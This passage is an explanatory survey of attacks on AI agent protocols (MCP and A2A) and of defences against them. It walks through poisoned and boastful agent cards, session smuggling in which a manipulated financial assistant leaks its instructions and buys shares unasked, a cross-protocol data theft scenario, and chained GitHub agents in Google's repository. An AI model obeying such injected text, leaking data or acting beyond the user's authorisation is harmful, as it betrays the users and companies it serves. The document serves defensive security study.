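Suppose Priya's assistant has one token for reading files and another for sending email. It reads a shared document containing an instruction to email Priya's contracts to an outside address, and it does so. Both tokens are valid, the assistant sends each to the right server, and their scopes cover the calls. OAuth can establish that Priya authorised the assistant to send email, but not that she wanted this email sent.

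### Limiting what an agent can do with a token

A stolen token is less useful if it expires quickly and works on only one server. If it expires after ten minutes, a copy in yesterday's log is useless. The specification requires servers to check that a token was issued for them, but it only recommends short lifetimes. An agent on a long job may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without the user's approval, so a thief will look for that instead. The rules for tasks don't cover the token's lifetime, so a job may continue after the company has cancelled the agent's access.

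Narrow scopes limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token or through prompt injection, much as file permissions do. But if a server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. Clients should also keep their earlier scopes when they request more, so an agent's permissions tend to grow. Server developers can help by listing only basic scopes, but this interrupts users more often.

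A separate identity for each agent lets a company shut down one agent without locking out its user. That identity is harder to preserve when an MCP server calls another service, because the new token should name both Priya and the agent acting for her. A request for MCP to support this kind of token exchange was still open in May 2026, and the July list of changes doesn't include it. The personal blog post *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes companies as improvising. A shared account for all agents is easier to set up, but then the other service can't identify whose request it is handling. A similar problem arises when agents delegate work to other agents.

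Confirmation suits actions that are costly or hard to undo. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* suggests asking the user before a production release or a refund. The July revision makes this easier for servers without sessions. Supabase, a database company, says in the Model Context Protocol announcement that it plans to ask before a query deletes data. But the answer reaches the server through the client, so the server can't tell whether a person clicked or the client approved the action itself. For a large payment, the service could ask the user to confirm on its own website.

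Logs should record the person, agent and tool involved in each call. The user and agent should be identified from the verified token, because the client details now sent with every request are self-reported. The revision sets a convention for a shared trace number, which can link the calls that one request set off across several services. An investigator could see from such a log that Priya's assistant emailed the contracts, but would also need the text the model had read to find out whether she asked for this or an instruction in a document prompted it.

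## Agent-to-agent protocols: false agent cards and misplaced trust

In A2A, an agent deciding whether to hand work to another relies mostly on the other agent's card, which may be false. A valid token shows a server which user an agent is acting for, but it doesn't help with this decision.

### How a model chooses an agent

The traveller's assistant needed an agent that gives driving directions. If it has several agents to choose from, a simple version of the choice works like this:

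1. A developer gives the assistant a list of web addresses where agents publish their cards.
2. The assistant downloads the cards.
3. It puts each agent's name and description into a prompt, along with the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model generates the name of the agent that seems to fit best.
5. Ordinary code sends the task to that agent's address.

This procedure does not test whether an agent can do what its card claims. In April 2025, The Hacker News reported that Tom Neaves of the security company Trustwave had won a task by making false claims on an agent's card.

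LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, Neaves's own account, describes four dummy agents on one computer. Three had modest descriptions: one repeated the user's words, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth, RogueAgent, supposedly did everything well, and its description included an order to always choose it. When Neaves asked what one pound was worth in dollars, the model wrote in its reasoning that the currency converter was directly relevant, but it picked RogueAgent for its versatility and supposed priority.

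An attacker who wins tasks this way receives the users' data and can return false answers. Neaves gives the example of an exchange rate altered so slightly that nobody notices.

Neaves believes a rogue agent could win every task, but he reports testing only one question on one unnamed model. The agent's description also combined exaggerated claims with an instruction, so the experiment can't show whether exaggeration alone would have worked. An attacker must first control an agent on the assistant's list. Neaves imagined breaking into one that was already there. Stav Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All* describes exploiting people's trust in language models, and the models' tendency to make things up, to get a user to install a malicious agent. Presumably the attacker publishes an agent under a name that a model has invented.

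### Orders in the card's text

Instructions in a card can do more than win tasks. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a simulated hotel booking in which the host agent, the one the user talks to, could send web requests, delegate tasks and run Python code. The attack had five steps:

1. Before any user made a request, the host downloaded and stored the agents' cards. One card's description contained malicious instructions.
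2. A user asked for a hotel and supplied a name, dates and payment card details.
3. The host put the request, all the stored cards and a list of its own tools into one prompt.
4. The model generated a plan that sent the whole booking to the attacker's web address, then delegated it to the hotel agent as usual.
5. The host carried out the plan.

The stolen data left through the host's own web tool, so A2A's security rules did not apply. The poisoned card seems to have belonged to the hotel agent, which would have received at least part of the booking anyway, so the theft is less impressive than it looks. But every stored card goes into the prompt, so a weather agent's card could contain the same instructions, and its owner could get the payment details even if the agent were never given a task.

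This is a form of tool poisoning in which the malicious instructions are in an agent card instead of a tool description. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also lists A2A versions of other MCP attacks, including rug pulls and agents whose names imitate those of trusted agents.

### Session smuggling

A remote agent may have good reason to ask questions during a task, such as which airport terminal the traveller wants. In session smuggling, a malicious agent uses these intermediate messages to manipulate the agent that gave it the task. Underhill's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2025) covered Unit 42's discovery of the technique that November.

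Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could look up a user's investments and buy shares. The financial assistant delegated market research to a second agent, a research assistant that Unit 42 had made malicious.

In one test, the user looked at a portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant forwarded the request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of seemingly clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the inputs they take, and its earlier conversation with the user. Its log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer.

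The other test assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, perhaps from the first attack. The research assistant sent extra "requirements" along with its work, and the financial assistant bought ten shares without asking the user. Unit 42 could watch the exchange in a developer's window, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary, which arrived as expected.

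Unit 42 says the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A and could work in any protocol that keeps a conversation's history. It considers MCP less exposed because MCP servers usually handle isolated calls and have no model of their own, but this distinction is too sharp, since an MCP server can have a model behind it and can request more input before it completes a call. Long conversations are normal in A2A, however, so a developer can't simply forbid them. Unit 42 reports no success rates, so its tests show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

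### From A2A to MCP

In May 2026 Mohiuddin, who also reported the forged-request flaws at Google and JPMorgan, proposed a broader category of attack. His preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes an attacker who gains access through one protocol and uses it to reach capabilities that only another protocol offers. In one of its scenarios, a malicious agent impersonates another agent to get from A2A to MCP. Against a company's purchasing assistant, such an attack could go like this:

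1. The attacker publishes an agent whose card imitates that of a pump supplier, and gets it onto the assistant's list.
2. The assistant uses A2A to ask this agent for the price of 200 pumps.
3. The false agent replies that it can offer a discount if it knows what the company paid other suppliers.
4. The assistant's model generates a call to the purchasing database, which the assistant reaches through an MCP server.
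5. The MCP server checks the assistant's token, finds it valid and returns the prices.
6. The assistant sends the prices to the false agent as part of the same A2A task.

The attacker never connects to the MCP server or holds a token for the database. The assistant is authorized to query the database and to send messages to a supplier, so neither protocol blocks these actions.

Mohiuddin calls this a new class of attack. The argument for his view is that each protocol's designers assumed theirs would work alone, and that a company testing its MCP servers and A2A agents separately could miss the route between them. The objection is that this is prompt injection carried out over more steps. The attack succeeds because a model follows text from an untrusted source, and the assistant is a confused deputy whichever protocol connects it to the database. Keysight's host leaked a booking in much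 the same way with an ordinary web tool.

The objection is mostly right. Mohiuddin's June draft for the IETF, which he signs as Syed, uses the more modest term "lateral-movement pattern". Lateral movement is the long-established name for an intruder's progress from one system to the next. The draft's example runs in the opposite direction, from MCP to A2A, and starts with an injected instruction. An attack that crossed protocols without prompt injection would be a better case for a separate name. But using a forged request from an MCP server to reach an internal A2A agent that has no login, for example, would still be ordinary lateral movement.

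Stanciuc reported five MCP servers that were repaired, but none of those cases shows anyone crossing from one protocol to another, so the question remains open. The idea is still useful for planning tests of what an agent can do with one connection after reading text from another.

### Two agents in a Google code repository

The clearest example from a working system comes from the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how researchers at Pillar Security found a way to make one AI agent in the repository start another. The agents communicated through GitHub comments rather than A2A, and neither agent was malicious.

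One agent sorted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Anyone could submit a pull request and so give this agent text to read, but the agent could only read, label and comment on pull requests. A more powerful agent, based on Google's Gemini, reviewed code and carried out other requests. It started only when someone with a trusted role posted a comment beginning with its name.

The sorting agent posted its comments through adk-bot, a normal user account with the trusted role of collaborator. An outsider could therefore start the powerful agent and write its instructions by getting the sorting agent to begin a comment with the powerful agent's name.

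Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the set-up. The sorting agent ignored his first attempts because its instructions were to apply the project's rules for contributors. He then wrote a proposal that followed the rules and presented the hand-over as a routine step. The sorting agent posted the comment, and the powerful agent started and listed its tools.

Google had set no limit on the commands the powerful agent could run, so an attacker could use the agent to steal its GitHub token. The token didn't have permission to change the code, but it could edit other people's comments and approve proposals in a bot's name. In Lisichkin's worst case, the attacker forges a record in which a person requests a review of a malicious change and the bot approves it. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have to accept the change, but it credited the report and hardened the repository.

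Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more workflows with the same weakness. One agent analysed public reports and could post the comment that started a second agent, which wrote fixes. The second agent's command tool accepted only commands beginning with `git` or `gh`, but `git` can start other programs. A stranger who opened a report could have run commands on the machine and copied adk-bot's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key. Pillar confirmed on 2 July that the workflows were gone. Google said an attacker's code would have gone through an internal review before reaching the official codebase.

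Pillar calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a production system. The weakness was in a production system, but Pillar's researchers carried out the attacks, and neither agent tried to recruit the other on its own initiative. The researchers ran at least the first attack in their own copy of the system.

### What A2A v1.0 provides

A2A cannot address some of these weaknesses, but version 1.0 of the protocol has rules for many of the others. *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial guide, summarises the protocol's rules for connections and logins. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes who may see a task and how a card can set permissions.

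| Protection | What version 1.0 provides | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | Production systems must use HTTPS | Clients should check the server's certificate, but this is only a recommendation |
| Login | Servers must authenticate every request in the way their card declares | The operator chooses the method, from an API key to certificates on both sides |
| Access to tasks | Servers must check what each caller may see or change | The server's developer has to write the check |
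| Permissions for each skill | A card can list the scopes that each skill needs | The server has to enforce them |
| Signed cards | A publisher can sign a card and a client can verify it | Both steps are optional |

Google's 2025 version of the specification already had the login rule. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists card signature verification, support for certificates on both sides and newer OAuth login methods among the additions.

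A2A's rules for tasks are stricter than those in MCP's new extension, which relies heavily on keeping task IDs secret. An A2A server must check a caller's access before it looks anything up, so someone who guesses an ID can't learn whether the task exists. Ghumare explains that version 1.0 also lets a client list its tasks. Before that, a client that lost its task IDs lost the work. MCP dropped this function, but A2A can offer it more safely because the server returns only the tasks that the caller may see.

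These protections will take time to spread. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript developer kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. The kits still support version 0.3, so a company may run old and new agents side by side for some time.

### What a signature proves

To sign a card, the publisher puts it into a standard form, because the same card can be written with different spacing or field order, and then signs the result with a private key. A client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card's contents.

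*Card Signing*, from the agent-building framework AG2, explains that an attacker who can alter an agent card can redirect tasks to another server, remove a login requirement or add false skills. Developers who use AG2 have to turn on signing and verification separately. *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, from the code-security company Semgrep, warns that optional signing helps impostors. A client that accepts unsigned cards gains little from verifying signed ones, because an attacker can remove the signature.

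*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent is safe or reliable. Even if Neaves had signed RogueAgent's card, the boast in it would still have been false. The client also needs to know which signers to trust, where to get their keys and what to do when a signer revokes a key. A2A leaves those decisions to the operator.

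Signatures do help if an intruder breaks into an honest agent's server, provided the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere. The intruder can then read the tasks the agent normally receives, but can't sign a new card that claims other agents' tasks.

### What carries over from ordinary services

Services in a data centre have long had to identify one another. With mutual TLS, each side of a connection presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This stops an impostor from connecting, and it works just as well for agents.

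An authenticated agent can influence its caller in more ways than a conventional authenticated service can. Suppose an online shop asks another company's service for the price of delivering a parcel. The reply should contain a number, and the shop's code treats it as one. A dishonest service can overcharge, but it can't easily make the shop's code send out the customer database. If the shop's agent asks a delivery agent the same question, the reply may be several paragraphs long, and any sentence in it can influence what the shop's agent does next.

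An honest delivery agent may still pass on a malicious instruction that it copied from a web page or another agent. Mutual TLS identifies the agent that sent the message, but not who wrote each part of it. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* is therefore right to look beyond the protocol. It describes A2A as designed for secure communication and attributes the main risks to how companies implement and use it.

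Developers can restore some of the old protection by requiring structured replies. If the shop's code accepts only a price and a delivery date, and discards everything else before the model reads the reply, an attacker has almost no room to insert instructions. This works for parcel prices, but not for a research summary, because free text is what makes the summary useful.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

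Almost all this evidence comes from demonstrations. Neaves, Keysight and Unit 42 attacked agents they had set up for the purpose. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling in real attacks. *Protocol Pivoting* describes scenarios rather than incidents. Pillar found real weaknesses in a live repository and recorded other people's prompt injection attempts there. Before Pillar's report, another researcher had made the live sorting agent print a harmless marker.

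The closest thing to a real attack by one agent on another came in February 2026 from hackerbot-claw, the AI bot that also broke into Trivy's pipeline. According to daily.dev's *AI-powered bot compromises GitHub Actions workflows across Microsoft, Datadog and CNCF projects*, it ran code on five of its seven targets in a week. It also attacked Claude Code by altering a `CLAUDE.md` file, which contains instructions for Claude Code, but Claude Code detected the injection at once. This attack did not use A2A, and the bot's successful attacks exploited more conventional flaws in build pipelines.

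Attackers may have ignored A2A because it is still much less common than MCP. Some attacks may also have gone unreported, since users rarely see the messages between agents. Systematic testing is also recent. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the first comprehensive security evaluation of systems that use A2A. Companies have good reason to fix these weaknesses while they build A2A systems, although there is no evidence so far that criminals are exploiting them on a large scale.

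### Choosing agents and limiting their authority

The simplest defence is an allowlist of agents that the company has approved, each with its address and signing key. The client should reject any other agent and any card without a valid signature. The company can also write its own description of each approved agent and show the model only that, so that exaggerated claims and hidden instructions in a card never reach the model. But someone has to update the descriptions when an agent changes, and the assistant loses the ability to discover useful new agents by itself, which is part of A2A's appeal. An allowlist also doesn't protect against hostile text in an approved agent's replies.

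Authority should shrink each time an agent delegates. If *A*₀ is the set of permissions that the user gives the first agent, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are those of the next two agents in the chain, then

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂.

Suppose a user lets an assistant read a calendar and spend up to $500 on a trip. The assistant gives a travel agent only the right to spend the $500, and the travel agent gives a hotel agent the right to spend $300. If the hotel agent is malicious, it can waste $300 but can't read the calendar. In Google's repository, authority grew instead. The sorting agent could only label and comment, but its borrowed user account meant it was able to start an agent that could run commands. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with few rights, and separating agents of different rank with a control that can't be forged through prompt injection.

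Reducing authority at each delegation doesn't stop session smuggling, because the hostile text reaches the delegating agent in the replies it receives. Unit 42's research assistant had no permission to buy shares, but it manipulated the financial assistant, which did. The delegating agent therefore also needs fewer permissions while it waits for a reply and reads it.

One way to decide which permissions an agent needs is to check each action against the user's original request. Unit 42 recommends saving a summary of the request at the start, comparing the remote agent's messages with it and ending the session if the conversation drifts. This might catch a sudden demand to buy shares during a search for news. It would be less reliable against questions about the user's portfolio, which could sound relevant to financial news, and a model that makes the comparison can be fooled too. A stricter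 version uses ordinary code to choose the tools before the conversation begins. A financial assistant doesn't need a trading tool to search for news, so it shouldn't have one until the task is over. This is harder for open-ended requests, where nobody knows in advance which tools the agent will need.

Unit 42 considers human confirmation the most effective defence for purchases and other serious actions, provided that the model can't influence the confirmation request. The application should pause and show the actual order, such as "Buy 10 shares", in a fixed window or a notification on the user's phone. This would have exposed the unauthorised purchase, but it probably would not have prevented the earlier leak. The financial assistant gave away the conversation in its answers to the other agent's questions, and few applications would ask a person to approve each answer.
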